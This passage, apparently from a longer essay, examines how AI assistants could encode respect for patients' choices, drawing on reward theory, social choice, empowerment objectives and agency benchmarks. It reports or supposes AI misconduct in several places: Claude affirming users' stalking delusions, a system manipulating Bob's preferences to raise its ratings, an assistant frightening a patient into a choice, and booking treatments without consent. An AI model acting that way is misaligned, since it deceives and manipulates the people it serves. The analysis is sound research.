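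Suppose the patient says "A" or "B", and the assistant then books A or B. The state records only that the patient is untreated, so the rewards for the two bookings, *q*(A) and *q*(B), cannot depend on what the patient said. To favor the patient's choice, *q*(A) must be greater than *q*(B) if the patient said "A" and smaller if the patient said "B", and no pair of numbers meets both conditions. A bonus for asking does not help, because the assistant would ask and then book whichever treatment had the higher reward, regardless of the answer.

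In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid may travel in any direction as long as it never changes direction. In another example of the same form, a robot has two situations and two actions, and should use each action in exactly one situation. For this second robot, any reward that makes both acceptable patterns optimal also makes the two unacceptable patterns optimal. Abel and colleagues also drew tasks at random in small environments, 200 at a time, and almost every batch contained some that no Markov reward could express, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

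*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if someone's preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some reward always fits them, as long as it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is the utility that the step adds. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, this axiom says that if two histories are equally likely, the person does not care which of them gets an extra step at the beginning. If the histories are "book A" and "book B" and the extra step is "the patient says A", anyone who values consent cares a great deal which booking that step comes before, so their preferences violate the axiom.

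As with promises, designers can fix this by adding history to the state. If the state records "untreated, asked for A", they can reward booking A and penalise booking B. In general this could require a complete memory of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that a machine with limited resources may be unable to compute such a reward. Most tasks need much less memory, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to reward machines, which track only the stage a task has reached, and to temporal logics, in which designers can write rules such as "never book before the patient has answered".

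Adding history to the objective still leaves a single number, which cannot represent incomparable options, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes. History also leaves out what would have happened if the patient had answered differently. Suppose an assistant asks, hears "B" and books B, but would have booked B whatever the patient said. The record looks the same as if the patient's answer had decided the booking. Requiring that the answer decide the booking is a goal about what is possible as well as what occurs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) treats such goals as a separate class and works out when a Markov reward can express them.

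Averaging over possible answers partly solves this problem. If there is some chance that the patient will say "A", ignoring the answer has a lower expected reward than following it. But if the assistant is certain that the patient will say "B", the two policies score the same, so the reward does not favor the one that would have followed a different answer.

### Restating duties as rankings

Some philosophers think the trick of enlarging outcomes works for any moral view. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory, you count whatever it forbids as making an outcome worse. In an example from Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), an absolute ban on lying becomes an instruction to treat one's own lies as infinitely bad. A rule against treating competent patients without their consent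 becomes a ranking that puts every future where the assistant breaks the rule below every future where it does not. If this always worked, a defender of preference models could say that a claim to decide for oneself is one more item to rank.

It does not always work. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, treats a moral theory as a function that takes an agent and a set of possible outcomes and returns the ones that the agent may bring about. He proves that such a theory amounts to maximising a single complete ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

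- **Agent neutrality.** Which outcomes are permissible does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always permissible.
- **Dominance.** If X is permissible and Y is wrong when both are available, then Y is wrong whenever X is available.

Dominance excludes a natural rule about autonomy. Suppose an assistant should go along with whatever treatment the patient picks, provided it is at least 80 per cent as good for them as the best one available. If the treatments are worth 100, 80 and 60, the patient may have either of the first two. If a new treatment worth 120 replaces the worst one, the cut-off rises to 96 and the treatment worth 80 becomes unacceptable, although the one worth 100 is available and acceptable in both cases. No fixed ranking of outcomes gives both results. Designers could include the menu in the description of each outcome, as with Sen's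 guest, but the objective would then no longer be a ranking of treatments.

The condition about dilemmas matters less to a designer. When one patient's right to decide conflicts with another's, an absolutist might say that every option open to an assistant is wrong. A ranking must make at least one option permissible. Since the assistant has to do something, judging every option wrong would not help it choose, though it might explain why somebody deserves an apology afterwards. Brown finds such dilemmas implausible and thinks that excluding them counts in consequentialism's favour.

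### One override to prevent five

Agent neutrality is the condition that matters most for respecting choices. Suppose doctors are about to impose treatments on five patients, and an assistant can stop them only by imposing one on a sixth. If its objective counts every override of a patient's choice as equally bad, whoever commits it, the assistant should treat the sixth patient. Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and thought it missed the point of rights. His side-constraints forbid you to kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing two.

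The usual way to restate Nozick's view as a ranking is to give each agent a separate one. For example, an assistant's objective might subtract 10 points for each override the assistant carries out and 1 point for each override by anyone else.

| | Assistant overrides one patient | Assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by the assistant | 1 | 0 |
| Overrides by doctors | 0 | 5 |
| Score if all overrides count equally | −1 | −5 |
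| Score if its own count ten times as much | −10 | −5 |

The weighted objective gives the answer that Nozick wanted, unless there are more than ten other patients. But it gives the opposite answer if the five overrides would be the assistant's own, perhaps because of a fault that it expects to develop next week. It would then compare −10 with −50 and override the first patient today. To prevent this, the ranking must also give special weight to what the assistant does now. And because a thousand copies of one model may be running at once, the designers would have to decide whether an override by another copy counts as the assistant's own.

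Brown denies that rankings of this sort are consequentialist, because there is no longer a single good that everybody should maximise. He also shows that many rankings fit the same verdicts, since nobody ever has to choose between an outcome in which they are the agent and one in which someone else is.

Neither objection is a problem for someone writing an objective for one machine, but they still have to explain where the extra weight comes from. If all six patients equally dislike being overridden, the shared reward of an assistance game favours overriding one to protect the other five. An assistant that refuses is following a principle that its designers supplied and that does not follow from adding up the patients' preferences.

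### Does the ranking explain the duty?

Even a ranking that gives all the right verdicts may give them for the wrong reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* traces this complaint to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who argued that if broken promises are bad at all, they are bad because it is wrong to break a promise. Christopher Howard sharpens the complaint with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. The natural reason to refuse is that the sixth person is not yours to use. Howard argues that the restated theory must instead base the refusal on your preference for not killing anyone yourself, which seems self-indulgent.

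Defenders reply that respect for the sixth person can be the reason you should prefer not to kill them, and that this preference then makes killing them wrong. The reply is coherent, but in giving it they concede that respect is the basic reason and the ranking is only an intermediate step. The method is also suspiciously easy to apply. You could use it to turn utilitarianism into a form of Kantianism by saying that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure.

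Restating a duty as a ranking can still be useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar does it to find out what his own non-consequentialist theory implies when people are unsure of the facts, because decision theory needs a ranking. An assistant is nearly always unsure whether it has understood a patient. But infinite penalties work badly under this kind of uncertainty. If an override is infinitely bad, a 1 per cent chance and a 50 per cent chance of one are both infinitely bad, so the assistant would have no reason to choose the safer action.

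The stronger reason to doubt the restatement is that it would reward an optimiser for manipulating people's choices. For the earlier patient, A is worth 1 and having someone else choose subtracts 0.3, so imposing A is worth 0.7. Frightening the patient about B until they ask for A is worth 1, because the outcome is then "A, chosen by the patient". Designers would rightly reply that a frightened choice should not count, but to write that down they must say what does count as someone's own choice, including how much the person has to understand and which kinds of persuasion are fair. They need a theory of autonomy to answer those questions before they can assign a number. If their answer is incomplete, the assistant has an incentive to find the gaps.

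### Counting freedom by the options

Economists have tried to put a value on choice without describing who chose or how. They rank menus (the sets of options open to a person) instead of the options themselves.

If people care only about what they end up with, a menu is as good as its best item. David Kreps proved in 1979 that people rank menus this way if their ranking is complete and transitive and they gain nothing from combining a menu with one that is no better (Ryan 2012, *Freedom of Opportunity*). Under this ranking, adding A to the menu is worthless for a patient who is sure to pick B.

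Kreps also explained why people might want more options than they will use. Suppose the patient is about to spend a week on a rehabilitation ward and is equally likely to come out caring more about years or more about mobility. Their utilities might be as follows:

| Menu | If years matter more | If mobility matters more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Only B | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
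| A or B | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

Keeping both treatments available is worth three points more than settling on either now. This value is easy to write into an objective, and it gives an assistant a reason not to book early. But it exists only because no one knows how the patient's tastes will develop. If the assistant could predict which treatment the patient would prefer after the week on the ward, it could cancel the other in advance without losing any points.

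Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a measure of freedom that did not depend on preferences at all. They proposed three axioms, each of which sounds harmless:

- Menus with only one option all offer the same freedom, since none offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If one menu offers at least as much freedom as another, it still does when the same new option is added to both, and the reverse also holds.

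Together with transitivity, these axioms imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. For example, the menus {A, B} and {C, D} must offer equal freedom, where C and D are any other treatments. {A} and {C} offer equal freedom, so adding B to both shows that {A, B} and {C, B} do too. {B} and {D} also offer equal freedom, so adding C to both shows that {C, B} and {C, D} do too, and by transitivity so do {A, B} and {C, D}. The same steps work for any two menus of equal size, and the axiom about two options makes larger menus rank higher.

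Under the counting rule, a choice between A and A+ offers as much freedom as a choice between A and B, although A+ is only the same treatment with six more months. Pattanaik and Xu called the rule naive and took their theorem as a reason to doubt the axioms. The axiom about adding an option is most likely the faulty one, because adding A+ to {B} gives the patient a real decision, while adding it to {A} gives them almost nothing to decide.

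Later measures, several of which Ryan surveys, fix this in different ways. One counts groups of similar options, so A, A+ and B make two groups. Another measures the range the options cover. A treatment with five and a half years and a mobility of 4.5 would add nothing to that range, because it lies halfway between A and B, though a patient torn between A and B might prefer it to both. A third counts only the options that would rank first under at least one set of preferences a reasonable person could have. This excludes A, because A+ is better on any reasonable view, but keeps A+ and B.

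Each repair reintroduces a judgement about what matters in the options, which the counting rule had avoided. None provides a rate for trading freedom against years of life, and a system that maximised a person's options would need one. Researchers have built objectives for maximising options, usually under the name of empowerment. A set of options also doesn't show who chooses among them. A doctor who removes the two worst treatments from a list of twelve reduces the patient's options but leaves them the decision. An assistant that keeps all twelve available and then picks one itself takes the decision away from the patient without reducing the options beforehand.

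### The prude, the lewd and one book

In a group, giving people control over their own lives can conflict with giving everybody what they want. Sen proved this in 1970 with an example about a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would like to read it, but would enjoy the thought of the prude having to read it even more.

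| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose we want a ranking of the three outcomes for the two of them together, and we think that what someone reads is their own business.

1. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is up to the prude. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "prude".
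2. Whether the lewd reads it or nobody does is up to the lewd, so "lewd" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both of them prefer the prude to read it rather than the lewd, so "prude" ranks above "lewd".

That puts "nobody" above "prude", "prude" above "lewd", and "lewd" above "nobody", so whichever outcome we choose, another ranks above it. Sen proved that any rule that always respects unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each will produce such a cycle for some set of preferences. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's does not assume that the group's ranking of two options ignores how people rank the others.

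A system with a single objective for both people avoids the cycle by giving up one of the conditions, usually the one about personal control. If each person's best outcome scores 2, their second 1 and their worst 0, the total is 3 if the prude reads the book, 2 if nobody reads it and 1 if the lewd reads it. A machine that maximised the total would make the prude read a book he does not want to read, partly because this would amuse his neighbour.

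Designers could exclude preferences about other people's lives. That would exclude the neighbour's preference, but also that of the daughter who wants her parent to take A and live for eight years. Her wish deserves to be considered but should not decide the matter, and a sum of utilities has no obvious way to ensure both.

### Rights as rules of the game

Nozick replied to Sen that rights do not belong in the ranking at all. In his account, people exercise their rights first, and each exercise fixes some feature of the world. The prude and the lewd each decide for themselves whether to read the book. Any collective ranking then applies only to what their choices leave open.

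In *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura used game forms to define the right to choose. A game form lists the actions each person may take and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. You have a right to choose your shirt if you may wear any shirt you own and nobody else's action can change which one you wear.

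They show with an example that this differs from having one's preferences prevail. Two people each put on a white or a blue shirt without seeing what the other has picked. The first most wants both of them to wear white but would most hate to be the only one in white, so he avoids that risk by wearing blue. The other turns out to be wearing white, and the first now wishes he had too. Under Sen's definition, the result violates his right, because he prefers an outcome that differs only in his own shirt. Yet he chose his shirt freely, though without knowing what the other person had chosen.

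This matches the complaint of a patient whose assistant secretly booked the treatment they would have picked. The patient received the treatment they preferred but never got to choose it. This also suggests a different design, in which designers remove "book a treatment before the patient has answered" from the assistant's permitted actions and let it maximise any objective using the rest, instead of scoring outcomes by how much the patient minds being left out. Such an assistant would not stop asking once it was 98 per cent sure, because its confidence would not affect what it may do. Nor would it override one patient to protect five.

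Such a rule cannot be expressed as a reward. Suppose designers tell an assistant to do as much good as possible while keeping the chance of an override at or below 10 per cent. Plan P does 10 units of good with a 20 per cent chance of an override, and plan Q does 5 units with none. The assistant must choose Q. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead. P's chance of an override falls to 10 per cent and its expected good to 5, while Q's expected good falls to 2.5, so the assistant should choose P. That reversal violates the independence axiom, so no utility function produces it. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a different example. A complete ban on overrides avoids the reversal but violates continuity, just as strict priority for years over mobility did.

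Sen's conflict persists under game forms. If the prude and the lewd each exercise their rights, the prude declines the book and the lewd reads it, though both would prefer that the prude read it. They could sign a contract, but someone would have to check that the prude actually read the book. Sen also objected that people choose the rules with an eye to their results. Whether you have a right to smoke in a shared room depends on how the smoke affects the others, so someone must evaluate outcomes before the rules are set. Hospitals make this kind of evaluation when they let adults refuse treatment but not take antibiotics on demand. Under the game-form view, this evaluation can shape the rules but plays no part in each patient's decision.

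### What people pay to keep a decision

Part of the worth of choosing may still be an ordinary good with a price. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz tried to measure it in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). This is difficult because people usually have other reasons for keeping control, such as expecting to make better decisions or disliking risk.

Their experiment had two parts. In the first, one participant (the principal) could keep a decision or hand it to another (the agent). Whoever made the decision chose a project and an effort level, and more effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal chose a project and an effort level in case they kept the decision, and also stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand it over. The agent did not know this minimum, so the principal had no reason to exaggerate it. At exactly that minimum,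 the principal should have found keeping the decision and handing it over equally attractive.

Each alternative amounted to a gamble with known prizes and odds. In the second part, the researchers presented the same gambles with no decision attached and found the certain sum that each principal considered as good as each gamble. On average, the gamble that principals had demanded in return for giving up control was worth 16.7 per cent more to them than the gamble they faced if they kept it. A principal whose own gamble was worth 100 points would therefore hand over the decision only for one worth about 117. If principals cared only about money and risk, they would have valued the two gambles equally. A large majority of principals put a positive value on control, and the value was higher when more money was at stake.

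This is good evidence that people value deciding for its own sake, because the comparison cancels out each person's attitude to risk. It also supports Russell's side of the argument, since researchers can estimate a premium like this and include it in a model of preferences. The figure will not transfer to medicine, because the stakes were small sums of money and people might pay far more to choose their own treatment, or pay to avoid choosing it.

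The design also limits what the premium can justify. Each principal set their own minimum for giving up the decision and kept it if that minimum wasn't met. An assistant that used the 16.7 per cent average to decide when to override a patient would be treating the terms on which people agreed to give up a decision as permission to take it without asking.

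## What happens when AI systems are built to protect human choice?

A premium for control, such as the 16.7 per cent figure, has to be added to some other account of what a person wants. Some researchers have instead made people's control the whole objective. Their assistants try to keep people able to reach whatever goals they have, without trying to learn what those goals are.

### Empowerment in bits

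Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the standard definition, which dates from 2005:

empowerment(*s*) = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

Here *s* is the current situation, *A* is the person's next action or series of actions, and *S*′ is the resulting situation. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about the result by knowing the action. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions. The formula does not include preferences.

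If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. Suppose a person on a 3 × 3 grid can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. From the centre they can reach five squares (counting the one they are on), so their empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a corner they can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. If a trolley blocks one of the squares next to the corner, they can reach only two, which gives 1 bit. An assistant that moves the trolley adds 0.58 bits without knowing where the person wants to go.

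Having more possible outcomes doesn't give a person more control unless they can influence which one happens. A lift with eight buttons gives a passenger 3 bits of control if each button takes them to a different floor, but none if the lift goes to a random floor whichever button they press.

### Assistants that do not infer goals

An early method estimated empowerment from how widely outcomes spread after random actions, which was hard outside simple environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced "effective empowerment", which measures how much a person's actions affect the future given how that person tends to act, rather than the most they could affect it. The aim was to help people reach the situations they want, not every possible situation. Assistants trained this way beat earlier methods on simple benchmarks, including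 a grid with obstacles, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough period, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well the person does on average. The proof assumes that the person acts roughly rationally, can eventually reach every situation, and is equally likely to have any goal. The last assumption is hard to accept for people, because they mostly care more about being able to walk than about the colour of the walls.

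Ellis and colleagues brought the idea to language models that help programmers. Coding assistants often write a long block that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. To train an assistant that stops in time, the researchers:

1. took a finished program and cut it at a random point;
2. had a language model estimate how probable the text after the cut was;
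3. kept the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold;
4. trained the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

The reasoning is that an action cannot carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action. Writing predictable code therefore gives the programmer little control, so the assistant may as well write it.

In simulations with a language model playing the programmer, one small assistant trained this way more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative. Eighteen people then compared it with a version of the same model without this training, whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Fourteen said they preferred the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1 per cent of them, compared with 6.2 per cent. They also deleted less of what they had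 accepted. Its suggestions were about half as long, so some of the benefit may come from interrupting less. The study did not include an assistant that tried to learn what the programmer wanted.

Leaving people the unpredictable parts works well for code but badly for the patient choosing a treatment. Ellis and colleagues expect that future agents could recognise when someone's action is predictable and take it for them. An assistant that was 99 per cent sure the patient would choose B could then book B. Effective empowerment gives it little reason not to, because a choice that could go either way is worth up to 1 bit, while one with a 99 per cent favourite is worth at most 0.08 bits. The original definition of empowerment avoids this problem, because two available treatments are worth 1 bit however predictable the patient is.

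### Trivial options and other people

The original definition has a different problem, which it shares with counting options as a measure of freedom. Suppose one assistant picks a patient's treatment but lets them choose among 1,024 wall colours. Another picks the colour but lets them choose between treatments A and B. The first leaves the patient with 10 bits of empowerment and the second with 1. Designers could again fix this only by judging which options matter, and empowerment was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary. Inferring what matters from actual behaviour does not reliably help either, since a patient chooses a treatment once but may adjust the lights every evening.

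The situation a person's actions can affect also includes other people. If an assistant persuades the patient's daughter to come whenever the patient calls, the patient gains empowerment through control over where the daughter is, but the daughter loses control over her own day.

Scarce resources cause similar conflicts. Suppose two patients share one adapted van. Whoever has it can reach eight places and the other can reach two, so one has 3 bits and the other has 1. The total is 4 either way, so maximising it does not settle who should get the van, and an assistant that works for only one of them has a reason to book it every day. Ellis and colleagues recognise that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power, and say that focusing on the human avoids this. But their experiments, like those of Myers and colleagues, involved one human at a time, so they could not show what happens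 when empowering one person disempowers another.

### Testing assistants for support of agency

Another approach is to list behaviours that support people's control over their lives and test for each. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, chose six. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and scored their quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another model, o3, marked the answers, starting at 10 points and deducting for specific faults. The averages for 25 models were:

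| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the message | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 34% |
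| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become a partner or adviser | 33% |

No developer did best at everything. Anthropic's models scored highest overall and highest on deferring important decisions, at 60 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for xAI's. But they scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In those tests, a user might value palindromes enough to give up money for them, and Anthropic's models were the most likely to steer the user back towards the money. Newer models were not always better. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. All 25 models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

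To check the marking, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. The marks from o3 agreed moderately with the people's average marks, and more closely than individual people agreed with one another. This is reassuring about the marking, but also suggests that people differ a lot over what supporting agency involves.

In the tests on important decisions, each user asks the model to decide, says they will act on its answer, and explains why they want help, for instance because they are under stress. The typical model hesitated but then made a recommendation, which lowered its score. Yet some of these users may be knowingly delegating the decision, and an assistant that refuses would be overruling that choice. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their definition of agency is open to dispute and warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

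### What happens in real conversations

Tests with invented users cannot show how often assistants weaken people's control in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

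A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings in a validation set were within one level of a human's. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations rather than individual conversations.

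Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude told users that a network of conspirators really was stalking them. At 100 million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 severe cases of this kind. Severe cases in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions were less common, though each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

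The rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5 per cent of those about health, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users had Claude write their messages to partners or relatives word for word. A few later told it they regretted sending them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their values in this way appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret following advice often don't return to tell the chatbot.

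In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share fell well below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted or judged against their own values. Ratings therefore seem to reflect a loss of autonomy only when users notice it.

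This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to protect autonomy by training on approval. The evidence is not conclusive, because people choose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that many people may want to defer. They then tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses barely changed how often the answer was disempowering. The reward model therefore did little to discourage such answers from Claude, though it did not encourage them as raw thumbs-up ratings might.

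### When the system changes what people want

An assistant that talks to the patient every day will influence the patient's preferences as well as discover them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents this with a changing state of mind, θ, which includes a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the machine can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by the person's old preferences and bad by their new ones.

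In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob does not want this and currently rates it at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at 100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0 and the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds, so the system converts him. The further ahead it plans, the more it gains from converting him.

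Designers could count only Bob's original preferences. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, though, it will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a drawback in each:

| Whose preferences count | Main cost |
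|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so they are easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any objection they had before they changed |
| The person's at the start | Can hold them to wishes they have outgrown |
| Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them develop further |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | May leave the system able to do almost nothing |
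| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still permits quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| One set that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set they might come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last rule allows a plan only if every version of the person judges it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob, only inaction qualifies, because his two selves disagree about everything else.

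RLHF is closest to the second rule because raters judge a response after it has influenced them. The thumbs-up ratings on Claude have the same weakness.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one correct rule, but they still hope that acceptable assistants can be built. People help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should be followed.

### Limits on influence

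Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is a mistake to look for a system that leaves preferences alone. People form preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions, so any assistant will affect them. They propose letting a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five limits:

- **Inner coherence.** It should not set the person's immediate wants against their longer-term goals and values.
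- **Reflective endorsement.** The person should not later reject the path their life has taken.
- **Bounded influence.** It should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity.** It should not increase the factual errors behind their preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure it is what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

Bounded influence limits how far the preferences a person would be expected to have with the AI system can differ from those they would have under some baseline, such as having no AI system or, for a pupil, having a human tutor. If *d*ₜ is the distance between these two sets of preferences at time *t*, the system must keep each *d*ₜ and their sum below fixed limits.

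Combining several limits works better than relying on one. Bob the convert is happy with how things turned out, so reflective endorsement alone would let the system convert him. Epistemic integrity would forbid it if the theories were false, and so would a strict enough limit on influence. However, a strict limit could also stop an assistant from arranging for the patient to visit a rehabilitation ward, if seeing what a mobility score of 2 means would change their mind in an afternoon. Most patients would want to make that change before choosing, even though it is large and rapid.

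Kanwal and Tran have not tested the proposal, and they leave open how to measure the distance, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. These choices would largely determine how the system behaves. Their framework's main advantage over a reward fitted to approval is that designers would have to state these choices.

### Preferences adapted to hardship

What a person would want without the AI system is a poor baseline when their circumstances have already distorted their preferences. A patient who stops wanting to walk after ten years in bed, in a hospital with no physiotherapy, has an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to the options available. An assistant that satisfies this preference helps keep the patient in bed. So does one that limits its influence on the patient, who would still not want to walk without it. Kanwal and Tran admit that their baseline is inadequate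 where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and say that protecting someone's agency may then require intervention.

Krook uses a harsher example to argue that contentment cannot make up for lost autonomy. Defenders of American slavery claimed that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that they sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook goes further, saying that people deprived of freedom cannot be truly happy. The example is a good reason to distrust reports that people under someone else's control are satisfied, especially when the controller makes the reports. But as a general rule, Krook's claim would let a machine dismiss anything a contented person said about their own life.

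Adapting can also be sensible. Another patient may have found, over the same ten years, that they enjoy a life of reading and friendship, and may be tired of visitors who assume they must long to walk. They might say exactly what the first patient says. To tell the two apart, an assistant could ask what each knows about physiotherapy, who limited their options, and whether they would like to try a session. Their response to a real offer is better evidence than their answer to a hypothetical question, because the first patient may have had no reason to think about walking while it was impossible. If a patient declines after a fair trial, repeating the offer every week would put pressure on them.

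### Paternalism in the name of autonomy

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They recognise that this would become paternalistic if a system had hidden beliefs about the good life and nudged everyone towards them. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which people ask a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Users could choose between an assistant that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development.

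Consent makes guidance much easier to defend, but it does not settle what to do when people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Refusing would follow the guidance she consented to but override what she wants now, while ordering the burger would defeat the purpose of her earlier request. The assistant could have asked her at the start how she wanted to be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a day's wait. She would then have chosen the terms herself, although she might still resent them when she wants a burger.

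Any system that protects autonomy against a person's stated wishes has to rely on some view of what autonomy is. Sharma and colleagues treat values as deep principles that people must discover for themselves, so an assistant that gives moral verdicts risks disempowering even users who ask for them. Someone who thinks autonomy means having authority over one's own decisions, which Enoch calls sovereignty, could reply that asking for a verdict is one way to use that authority. Sturgeon and colleagues deduct points from an assistant that agrees to be a user's companion, but admit that some people would see nothing wrong with this. Always obeying is not neutral either, since it puts a person's latest wish above everything they wanted before.

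When these views conflict, an assistant can often choose a response that intrudes very little by either standard. Suppose the patient says, "I'm exhausted, just pick one." The assistant could check that they know what A and B would each be like, tell them that neither is clearly better, and ask whether they would rather decide tomorrow. If they still want it to choose, it can. The patient keeps authority over the decision but has to go through a short conversation they had asked to avoid. In an acute crisis, even this conversation may be too much to ask, and Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should then come before empowerment.
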